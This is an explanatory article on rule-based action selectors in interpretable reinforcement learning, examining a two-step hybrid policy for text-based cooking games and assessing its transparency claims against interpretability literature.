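# Rule-Based Action Selectors: How Far Readable Rules Explain an Agent's Decisions

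## How does a two-step policy with readable rules choose an action?

A rule-based action selector is the part of an artificial agent that picks the agent's next action using rules a person can read. Some designers pair it with a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on many numerical parameters fitted to data. The network chooses a kind of action, such as cutting, and the rules then choose a specific action of that kind, such as slicing a potato. This design is meant to keep the abilities of neural networks while removing some of their opacity. A person reading the parameters of a large network can learn almost nothing about why it produced a particular output, which is a serious problem in fields like health care.

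*Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete agent of this kind that plays simulated cooking games. One part of its behaviour comes from a neural network trained on recorded games, and the other from rules that a counting procedure extracts from the same recordings.

### Agents, states and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current condition of the world it acts in (the environment), and performs one of the available actions. The environment then changes and returns the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names delayed consequences as one difference between reinforcement learning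 and one-step prediction. In a cooking game, for example, picking up a knife earns no points, but an agent without a knife cannot slice anything later.

A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible over a whole run. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives a common formula for that total, in which later rewards count for less:

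R = E( r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … )

Here E stands for the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the total reward that will follow from taking each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. A neural network that produces these estimates is called a deep Q-network, or DQN.

### The cooking games

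Text-based games describe every situation in words, and the player answers with short commands such as "take apple from fridge". *TextWorld* (2018) introduced a framework of the same name that generates such games automatically, so researchers can train an agent on some games and test it on others. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) used it to produce the cooking games that Mu and colleagues later adopted.

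In each game, the player must find a recipe, collect the ingredients and process them as the recipe requires. The player uses a knife to slice, dice and chop, a stove to fry and an oven to roast. Processing mistakes can't be undone. If the recipe requires a diced carrot and the player slices it, the game ends immediately.

Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) print the text of one such game in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*. The player stands in a kitchen with a closed fridge, an oven, an empty stove, a table with a knife on it, and a counter that holds a raw red potato and a cookbook. The recipe is to chop the potato, fry it and prepare the meal. The player earns one point each for picking up the potato, chopping it, frying it, preparing the meal and eating it, for a maximum of five. Opening the cookbook earns nothing, although it contains the recipe. Because the maximum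 differs between games, researchers report a normalized score, the share of the available points that the agent collected. Tuli and colleagues warn that an agent can score 75 per cent without ever finishing a meal, by collecting three points out of four in every game.

Mu and colleagues use four difficulty levels. The figures for actions and objects are averages over the games in a level.

| Level | Processing the recipe demands | Objects | Available actions | Locations | Ingredients |
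|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cutting only | 17.1 | 11.5 | one | one |
| 2 | cutting and cooking | 17.5 | 11.8 | one | one |
| 3 | none | 34.1 | 7.2 | nine | one |
| 4 | cutting and cooking | 33.4 | 28.4 | six | three |

Levels 1 and 2 take place in a single room. Level 3 involves no cutting or cooking, but the agent has to find its way around nine locations. Level 4 combines all of these tasks. Each level has 20 games for training, 20 for choosing the best version of the agent and 20 for the final test. The agent never sees the test games in training, but they come from the same generator and have the same difficulty level as the training games.

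### The state as a graph

The agent of Mu and colleagues receives each state of the game as a knowledge graph rather than as prose. The graph is a set of edges, each linking two things by a named relation. For example, (potato, in, player) means that the player is holding the potato. Other edges describe the map, such as (kitchen, north_of, bedroom), or the task, such as (potato, needs, sliced), which is part of the recipe.

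These graphs are small. Adhikari and colleagues count at most 99 entities and 10 types of relation in their games. The graphs are exact because TextWorld tracks every game in logical form and can export the result. Adhikari and colleagues' main agent had to build its own graph from the text, which introduces errors. Mu and colleagues give their agent the true graph, which includes facts that a human player would still have to discover.

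A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. It starts with a list of numbers for each node, a node being anything that the edges connect, such as the potato or the player. In every layer, the network combines each node's numbers with the sum or average of its direct neighbours' numbers. Researchers call this message passing. After one layer, the player's numbers can reflect the potato in the player's hand, and after two layers they can also reflect that the potato needs slicing. A network with L layers can only use information up to L edges away, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out. To classify the whole graph, the network merges the numbers of all the nodes. Mu and colleagues use a variant that takes the type of each relation into account, so that "in" and "needs" can have different effects, and they initialise it partly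 with numbers that encode the meanings of the words in the graph.

### Dividing the decision

An ordinary agent for these games scores every available action with one network. Mu and colleagues replace that network with two functions. They first sort all possible actions into K action types, A₁ to A_K, in such a way that every action belongs to exactly one type and K is far smaller than the number of actions. For a state s, the policy then computes:

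f_p(s) = k

f_s(s, A_k) = a

The action pruner, f_p, is a graph neural network that outputs an action type, identified by a number k. The action selector, f_s, then applies rules to the actions of that type and returns one of them, a. Mu and colleagues compare this to how people handle a problem that spans several fields, first deciding which kind of expert to consult and then looking for the specific answer.

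Mu and colleagues divide the decision this way because they guess that choosing the action type is the harder step. It may require combining facts that are several edges apart in the graph. For instance, whether it is time to prepare the meal depends on the condition of every ingredient in the recipe. A graph neural network can learn such combinations. Once the type is fixed, they expect much simpler reasoning to be enough. For example, how to cut the potato depends on edges that touch the potato directly.

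### Learning from a teacher

Neural networks are usually trained by moving each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the result. Rules that count edges provide no such direction, so this method cannot train both halves of the policy together. Mu and colleagues therefore train the two halves separately, on recordings of another agent.

This teacher is a DQN agent with its own graph neural network. It scores each available action in a given state separately, so it can handle states with different numbers of actions. After training, it plays the training games almost perfectly, which is all the design requires. The teacher need not be interpretable or play well in games it was not trained on.

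The teacher's play supplies 300,000 states, each labeled with an action. During collection, the agent occasionally takes a random action instead of the highest-scoring one, a standard technique called ε-greedy exploration. These random actions lead to states that a near-perfect player would rarely reach, and this variety improves the two-step policy.

Next, each action label has to become an action-type label. Mu and colleagues group the actions by meaning and require that all actions of one type fit the same sentence template. "Slice potato with knife" and "dice cheese with knife" both fit "verb object with knife" and count as "cut" actions. "Take apple from fridge" fits "take object from receptacle". The grouping function is specific to cooking games, so a policy for another domain would need a new one.

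Mu and colleagues do not say how they group movement commands such as "go east", which matter a good deal in levels 3 and 4. All directions might share a template like "go direction", in which case the rules would have to pick the direction. Or each direction might be its own type, as in the system that *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) describes, where "west" is a complete template with no slot for an object. With separate types, the action selector would have only one candidate, and the neural network would in effect decide where the agent goes.

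With the types in place, training the action pruner is a conventional classification problem. For each state sᵢ the network outputs a probability for every action type, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

− Σᵢ log P(kᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over the recorded states, and P(kᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the labeled type. The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the types of the teacher's actions. Mu and colleagues expect learning to predict types to take fewer examples than learning to score every action, because the network only has to distinguish a few types.

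### Mining the rules

The rule for an action is its supporting edge set, which contains the edges whose presence counts in favour of that action. Mu and colleagues find these sets with a simple rule miner they built, because existing miners such as Apriori and FP-Growth are not designed for knowledge graphs.

The miner begins by replacing particular words with placeholders. For example, in a recorded state labelled "dice apple with knife", it writes "object" wherever "apple" occurs in the action or the graph, and it replaces the verb in the same way. The edge (apple, in, player) becomes (object, in, player), and (apple, needs, diced) becomes (object, needs, verb_passive), where "verb_passive" stands for "sliced", "diced" or "chopped", whichever matches the verb in the action. States about apples, potatoes and carrots then contain the same abstract edges, so one abstract rule can cover the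 whole action type.

The miner then counts. For each abstract edge e and action type k it computes two frequencies:

freq_k(e) = the share of type-k states that contain e

freq(e) = the share of all recorded states that contain e

From these it derives the importance of the edge for the action type:

I_k(e) = freq_k(e) · log(1/freq(e))

The formula adapts tf-idf, a statistic that scores a word highly for a document if the word is frequent there and rare in the rest of the collection. Here the states of one action type replace the document, and edges replace words. For cutting, for example, an edge scores high if it is usually present when the agent cuts something and usually absent otherwise.

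As an invented example, suppose the recordings consist of 1,000 states, of which 100 are labelled "cut". The edge (object, in, player) occurs in 98 of the "cut" states and in 200 of all 1,000 states, so freq_k(e) is 0.98 and freq(e) is 0.2. With the natural logarithm, log(1/0.2) is about 1.61, and the edge's importance is 0.98 × 1.61, or about 1.58. In a game with only one room, the edge (player, at, kitchen) is present in every state, "cut" or not, so its importance is 0 because log(1/1) is 0. An edge that occurs in 2 per cent of the "cut" states and 2 per cent of all states also has a low importance, about 0.08.

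The rule includes each edge whose importance exceeds a threshold τ. Mu and colleagues use the same threshold for all action types but don't report its value or the base of the logarithm. Changing the base multiplies every importance by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

For the "cut" type in level 1, the miner found four edges. The last column fills in the placeholders for the action "slice potato with knife".

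| Abstract edge | Importance | Edge for "slice potato with knife" |
|---|---|---|
| (object, in, player) | 1.7004 | (potato, in, player) |
| (object, needs, verb_passive) | 1.6659 | (potato, needs, sliced) |
| (object, part_of, cookbook) | 1.0058 | (potato, part_of, cookbook) |
| (object, is, uncut) | 0.9837 | (potato, is, uncut) |

The rule favours cutting an item that the player is holding, that the recipe requires to be cut in this particular way, that belongs to the recipe and that has not yet been cut. Mu and colleagues describe all four edges as prerequisites of the "cut" actions.

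Since freq_k(e) cannot exceed 1, an importance of 1.7004 means that the player is holding the object in at most about 18 per cent of all recorded states, if the logarithm is natural. The edge for "uncut" has the lowest score of the four, yet it may well be present in every "cut" state. If so, its score implies that it is present in about 37 per cent of all states. An edge can therefore have low importance because it is common in other states, even if it is always present at the moment of cutting.

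### Scoring three ways to cut a potato

When the agent plays, the action selector takes the abstract rule for the chosen type and fills in the placeholders separately for each available action a. This gives the supporting edge set SE(a). The selector counts how many edges of that set occur in the current graph s and returns the action with the highest count:

f_s(s, A) = the action a in A that maximises |s ∩ SE(a)|

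The symbol ∩ denotes the edges that the two sets share, and the vertical bars denote the number of those edges. Every edge counts as one, regardless of its importance score, which only determines whether the edge enters the rule.

Consider a small kitchen with these eight edges:

- (player, at, kitchen)
- (fridge, is, closed)
- (knife, in, player)
- (potato, in, player)
- (potato, needs, sliced)
- (potato, part_of, cookbook)
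- (potato, is, uncut)
- (potato, is, raw)

Suppose the action pruner has output "cut", and the game offers three actions of that type: slice, dice or chop the potato with the knife. The selector checks four edges for each action.

| Edge in the rule | Slice potato | Dice potato | Chop potato |
|---|---|---|---|
| (potato, in, player) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (potato, needs, sliced / diced / chopped) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
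| (potato, part_of, cookbook) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (potato, is, uncut) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

The selector returns "slice potato with knife". Three of the edges give the same result for all three actions, so the recipe edge alone decides between them. The other three matter when there is more than one thing to cut. If the player also held an uncut carrot that the recipe does not mention, "slice carrot" would score 2, one point each for being in hand and uncut. The other four edges in the graph do not affect the scores. That includes (knife, in, player), because the mined rule contains no edge about the knife.

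Once the potato is cut, the agent receives a new graph. The action pruner outputs an action type for that graph, perhaps "cook" or "prepare" depending on the recipe, and the selector applies the rule for that type.

### What the designers claim

Mu and colleagues argue that this agent's decisions are transparent because the process runs in two visible steps and people can easily interpret how the rules reach their result. For any cut the agent makes, a reader can look up the action type, the list of supporting edges and the score of each alternative.

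They also claim that people can check the agent by reading its rules. They argue that it is not hard to verify that the selector works correctly, because the four edges in the "cut" rule show what its choice depends on. They conclude that the agent "can certainly select the correct 'cut' action even in unseen test environments". They also report test scores and trials with corrupted graphs, but they base this certainty on the rule itself.

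## What would make such a policy transparent?

Whether this agent is transparent depends on what the word means, and researchers don't agree on that. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Transparency usually means something narrower. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes it as understanding the mechanism by which a model works. Lipton found that many papers call their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and argues that such a claim means little unless the author defines the term. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and still found no consensus on how to classify them.

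### The designers' own standard

Mu and colleagues choose an undemanding definition of transparency, which they borrow from image recognition. Researchers in that field interpret a network by finding the region of a picture that gets the most attention. For a policy that reads graphs, the counterpart is the set of edges that mattered most to the decision.

The policy's choice to slice a potato instead of dicing it passes this test, because a reader can compare the scores and see that (potato, needs, sliced) made the difference.

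A common way to explain an image recognition model's output is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence the output. These maps often leave out too much. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture mattered but not how the network used them. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation that lists the inputs that mattered "attribute identity" and one that also covers how the model used them "attribute use".

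By that distinction, the action selector does better than its designers ask, since its scores show how it used each edge as well as which edges mattered. The action pruner does worse, because the supporting edges of "cut" come from counts over the teacher's recordings and so cannot show which edges led the network to output "cut". Mu and colleagues write that they "did not really expect" their networks to be very interpretable, because the selector is meant to provide the interpretability.

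### Working out a decision by hand

Lipton's strictest notion of transparency is simulatability, which requires that a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough that the exact cut-off rarely matters for a very large model.

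The action selector passes this test. To choose among three ways to cut a potato, a person looks up four edges for each action, twelve in all, and compares the three totals. An average state in level 4 offers about 28 actions. Even if they all belonged to one type with a four-edge rule, a person would need only about 110 lookups.

The action pruner fails because its network would take a person too long to work through by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that the graph has 20 nodes and the network stores 100 numbers for each. A layer that converts each node's 100 numbers into 100 new ones needs at least 10,000 multiplications per node, or 200,000 in total. At one multiplication per second, eight hours a day, that layer would take a person a week. The policy as a whole also fails, although it passes its designers' test, because nobody can work out the action without the action type.

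The selector counts as transparent because its rules are short. Lipton argues that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, adds that tracing one path through a program is not enough, since even a hopelessly complicated program may have one simple path, such as one that immediately produces an error message. A person who has worked through the "cut" rule therefore still has to read the rules for taking, cooking and every other action type before calling the selector transparent.

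### Measuring simulatability without people

Studies with people could show how much calculation is too much, but they are slow and expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measurements that a computer can make instead. Inference time, the time the policy takes to choose one action, approximates the effort of tracing one decision, and the policy's size in bytes approximates the effort of reading all of it. The two can diverge because a decision tree may have thousands of branches, while a single decision follows only one path through them.

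Raw measurements would be misleading because one line of code can call a library that multiplies whole tables of numbers at once. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that lists every operation and runs them in order. In MountainCar, a simple driving task, the unfolded linear policy consists of three weighted sums, one for each action, and a few comparisons that find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got almost the same values regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts earlier research in which people judged models of different sizes differently.

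To test the method, they trained simple models to imitate neural networks that already performed well. This produced about 40,000 policies: roughly 35,000 for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The simple models included linear formulas, decision trees and very small neural networks.

Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by inference time, but a neural network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No class of policy was best on every task. A neural network best balanced performance and simulatability in LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, while a tree did so in Pong. Simpler policies did not always perform worse, and in Pong only fairly simple ones succeeded. But none of the simple policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game that describes each state with 180 numbers,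 compared with 20 for Pong.

These results fit earlier user studies, which is some reason to trust the measurements, but Kohler and colleagues did not test them on new readers. The measurements also do not capture meaning. Replacing the edge (potato, needs, sliced) with a code such as "x17" would, if anything, make the program smaller, but a human reader could no longer understand the rule.

Kohler and colleagues see no obstacle to measuring policies that combine different kinds of model. For the two-step policy, the unfolded program would have to include the neural network, because the selector has no rule to apply until the network outputs an action type. The policy's total size and inference time would each be the sum of the values for the two steps, and the network would account for most of both totals.

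Measuring only the selector would also let a designer game the test by dividing the action types until each contained a single action. The selector would then look perfectly simulatable because it had nothing to decide, while the network made the entire decision. If Mu and colleagues' agent treats each direction of movement as its own type, this already happens whenever it walks.

### Understanding the parts and the training

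A model that is not simulatable may still be transparent in a weaker sense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability as the most demanding of Lipton's three notions of transparency, because any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The action selector largely meets this standard, since its inputs are short phrases about potatoes and knives and its only calculation is counting. Its importance scores are harder to interpret. Lipton warns that numbers that look meaningful can be fragile. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether a model also includes factors such as old age. Similarly, an edge's importance depends on how common the edge is in the recordings, so taking more random actions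 during collection could push it above or below the threshold τ and change the rule. The action pruner's network is not decomposable, because only its input graph and output action type have clear meanings, and no designer assigned a meaning to the numbers in between.

Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton defines it, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but deep learning has no such guarantee on a new problem. Only the rule-mining step is algorithmically transparent, since the same recordings and threshold always yield the same rules. The recordings come from a teacher trained by deep reinforcement learning, and the action pruner is also a deep network.

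Some later authors use "transparent" differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. The two-step policy could meet that standard if its designers published every parameter, but so could any neural network whose parameters were published. Sheh and Monteath point out that a printout of a network's weights and activations is technically an explanation, but useless for all but the most trivial problems.

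### Interpretable by design

Rudin argues against opaque models because explanations produced afterwards can be wrong. The usual method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but if the two agree only 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the reader can't tell which. Rudin therefore wants designers to use models that people can understand directly. The form of such a model is constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the domain.

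Rudin also denies that this has to reduce accuracy. One example is a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, it performs about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

The selector meets Rudin's standard. It applies the mined rules itself, so they are faithful to its own calculation, whether or not they match that of the opaque teacher whose play they came from. The teacher no longer acts after training, so the rules are not the kind of imitation that Rudin rejects. Four edges also fit within the seven or so items that Rudin says a person can handle at once. The action pruner, however, is the kind of black box Rudin wants to avoid.

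Rudin would then ask whether the network is necessary. Mu and colleagues replaced it with a different kind of graph network and found almost no change in the scores, but they did not try a decision tree or a rule list. They argue that choosing an action type requires combining distant facts, which networks do well. But the graphs consist of clean, meaningful facts, and Rudin expects simple models to perform about as well as complex ones on such data. Her examples mostly involve single predictions about people or equipment, so they don't show whether this holds for an agent that makes a long series of decisions. An experiment with a readable action pruner would settle that question.

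### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the general procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the data and the hardware. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, scientists who compared two standard cosmology programs found coding errors that had gone unnoticed even though both programs implemented the same model. When cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope's electronics, a person can't find the problem by studying the algorithm or the code.

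A reader needs the algorithm, the code and a record of the run to explain what the agent does with the potato. Suppose an error leaves the edge (potato, needs, sliced) out of the graph, so that slicing, dicing and chopping score three points each. The algorithm returns the action with the highest score, but the published formula doesn't cover ties. The tie-breaking rule is in the code, which might take the first action on the list. Only a record of the run would show that the edge was missing.

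The action selector has functional transparency, and its designers could provide the other kinds by publishing the code and logging each graph and score. The action pruner is harder to make transparent, because it would lack functional transparency even with the code and a complete log. Creel observes that a person with access to a small network's weights can trace its calculations, and so know in a sense how the code works, but still not know why the network classified an input as it did.

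### What readers make of it

The verdicts so far come from examining the policy. Doshi-Velez and Kim object to judging interpretability this way, comparing it to "you'll know it when you see it". They distinguish three kinds of test. Application-grounded tests have real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks and often lay people. Functionally-grounded tests use a formal measure and no people, and they make most sense once human studies have validated the measure. Researchers should choose the test that matches their claim.

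Mu and colleagues claim that people can easily interpret their rules, but they support this with an example rule and no human test, so by this standard the claim is unproven. A suitable experiment would be what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, in which participants see a graph and an explanation of the policy and then predict the action. If the experimenter also revealed the action type, the experiment would test only the selector. Similar experiments on other rule-based models have had mixed results, so nobody should assume success.

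Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. Readers also need background knowledge to reason correctly about what they see in the model. A large decision tree is transparent, yet it may overwhelm anyone who tries to read it. Even small trees can mislead. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people asked to name a tree's most important feature tended to pick the one at the root, which is not always right.

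The "cut" rule can be misread in a similar way. Its table gives holding the object a much higher importance than the object being uncut. A reader could easily conclude that the agent gives more weight to holding the object, but the selector counts both edges equally. The rule is fully visible, but a reader needs to know the scoring formula to understand it. On Sokol and Vogt's view, even the selector is therefore comprehensible only to people who know the formula.

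### The case for partial transparency

Some researchers accept that part of a system will stay opaque. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry and Laberge (2023) study systems that send each input either to readable rules or to a black box. Their method performed as well as the black box alone, and sometimes better, while part of the system was transparent. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) similarly calls it "overkill" to use a black box for every input.

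Mu and colleagues call such systems "horizontal" and their own "vertical", and the difference weakens the analogy. In a horizontal system, a person whose case goes to the rules can get a complete explanation, but the two-step policy uses the neural network in every decision, so it can never provide one. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) rates horizontal systems by the share of inputs that the interpretable part handles alone, from 0 for a pure black box to 1 for a stand-alone interpretable model, and the two-step policy would score 0 on this scale.

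That score understates the benefits of the design. Creel argues that partial transparency is worth having if it serves a particular purpose, and finding faults is one such purpose. If the agent dices a potato that should be sliced, the fault lies in the selector or in the graph, and the scores help developers tell which. If it cuts the potato when it should be looking for a missing ingredient, the fault lies in the action pruner. Developers can't separate faults this way in an agent that scores every action with a single network. The partly readable policy is therefore better than an opaque one for finding faults, though a developer who traces a fault to the pruner still has to deal with a neural network that nobody can read.

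## Does the rule state why the action was chosen?

Suppose the action pruner has correctly output "cut", so that only the rules matter. The agent holds a potato, and the selector slices it. The "cut" rule lists four edges that count in favour of slicing, but three of them count just as much in favour of dicing, which would end the game. Only the fourth explains why the selector sliced the potato instead of dicing it. Readers without the scoring formula can't tell which edge that is, and will naturally take all four as the reasons for the action.

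### A checklist that runs as a vote

Mu and colleagues call the four edges "prerequisites" of the "cut" actions. Their rule therefore reads as a conjunction, in which a single missing condition blocks the action.

The selector counts the same edges as votes and picks the candidate with the highest total, however low that total is. This makes no difference when the graph is accurate and the action type is correct. The right cut scores 4, and every wrong cut scores 3 or less because it lacks at least the matching "needs" edge.

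The choice between two ways of cutting the same potato comes down to a subtraction:

score(slice potato) − score(dice potato) = [potato needs sliced] − [potato needs diced]

Each bracket is 1 if the graph contains that edge and 0 if it doesn't. The other three edges cancel out, even (object, in, player), which has the highest importance score in the rule. Holding the object may never affect any choice, because every candidate gets that point if the game offers "cut" actions only for food in the player's hands.

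### Ties, and no way to abstain

The vote and the checklist give different results when the graph is wrong or there is nothing to cut. The table compares them in four situations, each after the pruner has output "cut". These results are calculated from the formula, and Mu and colleagues report no experiment on them.

| Situation | Top scores | Checklist | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate graph, potato needs slicing | slice potato: 4 | slice potato | slice potato |
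| The potato's "needs" edge is missing | slice, dice and chop potato: 3 each | no action | three-way tie |
| The potato's "uncut" edge is missing, and the player also holds a recipe carrot that needs no cutting | slice potato: 3; slice, dice and chop carrot: 3 each | no action | four-way tie |
| The player holds only an uncut carrot that the recipe does not mention | slice, dice and chop carrot: 2 each | no action | three-way tie |

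Since the published formula doesn't cover ties, the outcome of a tie depends on the program's code. If the program picked at random among three ways to cut the potato, it would ruin the meal two times out of three. Some ties are harmless. If a player holds a potato that needs slicing and a carrot that needs dicing, the two correct actions score 4 points each, and the player can do either first.

The formula also always returns an action, even if every candidate scores 0. A low winning score would be a useful warning that the graph or the action type is wrong, but the selector doesn't check for one. The designers could require a full score, so that the agent acts only when every condition holds, but the agent would then tolerate fewer errors. For example, if the player holds only the potato and the graph lacks its "uncut" edge, slicing still beats dicing by 3 to 2, but an agent that required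 a full score would not act.

### Companions of the teacher's actions

An edge can pass the rule miner's frequency test even if it neither caused the teacher's cuts nor was a good reason for them. The teacher is a neural network, so the recordings show what was true when it cut something, but not which of those facts it used.

The edge (object, part_of, cookbook) probably adds nothing once the "needs" edge is present, because a potato that the recipe needs sliced already belongs to the recipe. It appears in the rule because a near-perfect player rarely cuts anything that isn't in the recipe.

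The miner can also leave out a real prerequisite. Every "cut" action uses the knife, yet the rule contains no edge about the knife. The importance formula may be the reason, since it gives a low score to any edge that appears in most states. Suppose the agent picks up the knife early and holds it in 80 per cent of all recorded states. Even if it holds the knife in every "cut" state, the importance of an edge for holding the knife is only 1 × log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, compared with 0.98 for the weakest edge in the rule.

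In games with several rooms, a rule could include an irrelevant edge. If the agent spends a third of its time in the kitchen but does all its cutting there, (player, at, kitchen) has an importance of log 3, or about 1.10, which is higher than the importance of two of the four edges in the level 1 rule. The edge would never change a choice, because it would add a point to every candidate, but a reader would see the kitchen listed as a reason for slicing the potato.

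The quality of the mined rules depends on the teacher. When Mu and colleagues used a teacher that acts at random, the two-step policy's score on the level 1 test games fell from 100 to 15 per cent. The pruner learned from the same recordings, so the rules may account for only part of the drop. With a hand-written teacher that solves the games perfectly, the policy scored the same as with the neural teacher. Developers could at least look up why the hand-written teacher made each recorded cut.

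### The smallest sufficient reason

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys a field that holds answers to "why?" to a stricter standard. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output, whatever the other facts are, and that contains nothing superfluous. For an input v with output c, a set S of features is sufficient if:

for every input x that agrees with v on all features in S, the model outputs c

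An abductive explanation is a set of features that is sufficient for the output, but would not be if any feature were removed. A contrastive explanation shows why the output was not something else. It is a minimal set of features whose change could alter the output.

The abductive explanation for slicing the potato rather than dicing or chopping it consists of three facts: the graph contains (potato, needs, sliced), and it contains neither (potato, needs, diced) nor (potato, needs, chopped). If recipes never require two kinds of cut for one ingredient, the first fact is enough by itself, so the explanation is that the recipe requires the potato to be sliced.

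Mu and colleagues cite a textbook by Christoph Molnar for the idea that a good explanation is contrastive, and they argue that the crucial edges meet this standard. A comparison of the scores is contrastive, but the list of four edges isn't, because three of them hold equally for the alternatives.

The explanation is easy to find because the selector only counts. To test whether a set of facts guarantees slicing, a person assumes that every other edge turns out as badly as possible for slicing and checks whether slicing still beats each rival. Other kinds of readable rules can be much harder to explain.

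### Redundant conditions in decision trees

A decision tree tests features of the input one at a time, and each result determines the next test. The obvious explanation of its output is the path, which is the full list of test results. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show that paths often contain redundant conditions, which can be deleted because the remaining conditions still guarantee the same output. In one published tree for tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five features, but the values of two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. Izza and colleagues confirmed this by trying all eight combinations of values for the other three.

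A path can contain any number of redundant conditions. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of 100 sensors detects smoke. A tree must test the sensors one at a time, so one of its paths lists 99 sensors that detected nothing before the one that did, even though that last sensor fully explains the alarm. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that represents such a function exactly, even the smallest, has a path like this.

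Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined published trees designed to be as small and accurate as possible and found redundant conditions in 55 to 75 per cent of their paths. In some trees learned from more complex data, the redundant features on a path outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one. A program can remove the redundant conditions almost instantly, but few people would spot them by looking at the tree.

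Marques-Silva (2023) notes in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that a redundant explanation is not wrong. Such an explanation can still direct people to irrelevant features or contain more items than they can keep in mind. Izza and colleagues give the example of unnecessary conditions distracting a doctor from the symptoms that are crucial for the diagnosis.

### Rules that depend on other rules

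In a decision tree, every input follows exactly one path. In a collection of separate rules, several can apply at once. Imagine that Mu and colleagues replaced the neural network with two readable rules for choosing the action type:

- Cut the potato if the recipe needs it sliced, it belongs to the recipe and it is uncut.
- Cook the potato if the recipe needs it fried and it is raw.

The condition that the potato belongs to the recipe is redundant, because a recipe that needs the potato sliced must include it. A raw, uncut potato that needs both slicing and frying matches the conditions of both rules, which recommend different actions. Researchers call this negative overlap.

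The designers could resolve the conflict by putting the "cut" rule first, producing a decision list, in which the first rule that applies determines the output. But the order changes what the "cook" rule means. The agent no longer cooks every raw potato that needs frying, because it first cuts any that also need slicing. When the agent does cook a sliced potato, a sufficient explanation has to add that the potato is already cut, which the "cook" rule doesn't mention.

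Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, work through an abstract list of six rules and a default, which applies when no other rule does. For one input, the rule that applies tests features 2, 4 and 6, but the correct explanation consists of features 3, 4 and 6. Feature 3 is necessary because an earlier rule could otherwise apply. Feature 2 is irrelevant because, if it changes, a later rule gives the same output. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves misread the list when they write that the default rule applies to an input in which every feature is 0. The fifth rule already applies to that input.

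In an earlier paper, *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, the same two researchers, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), proved that no algorithm can find an abductive explanation for every decision list in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof builds on the difficulty of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets a set of constraints. A related construction in the same paper turns such a problem into a decision list. Each constraint becomes a rule that outputs "no" if the input violates it, and the default output is "yes". The list can output "yes" only if the problem has a solution, so anyone who could quickly tell whether it ever does could quickly solve any such problem. Marques-Silva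 and Ignatiev later proved that it is similarly hard to decide whether any change to the input would change a list's output.

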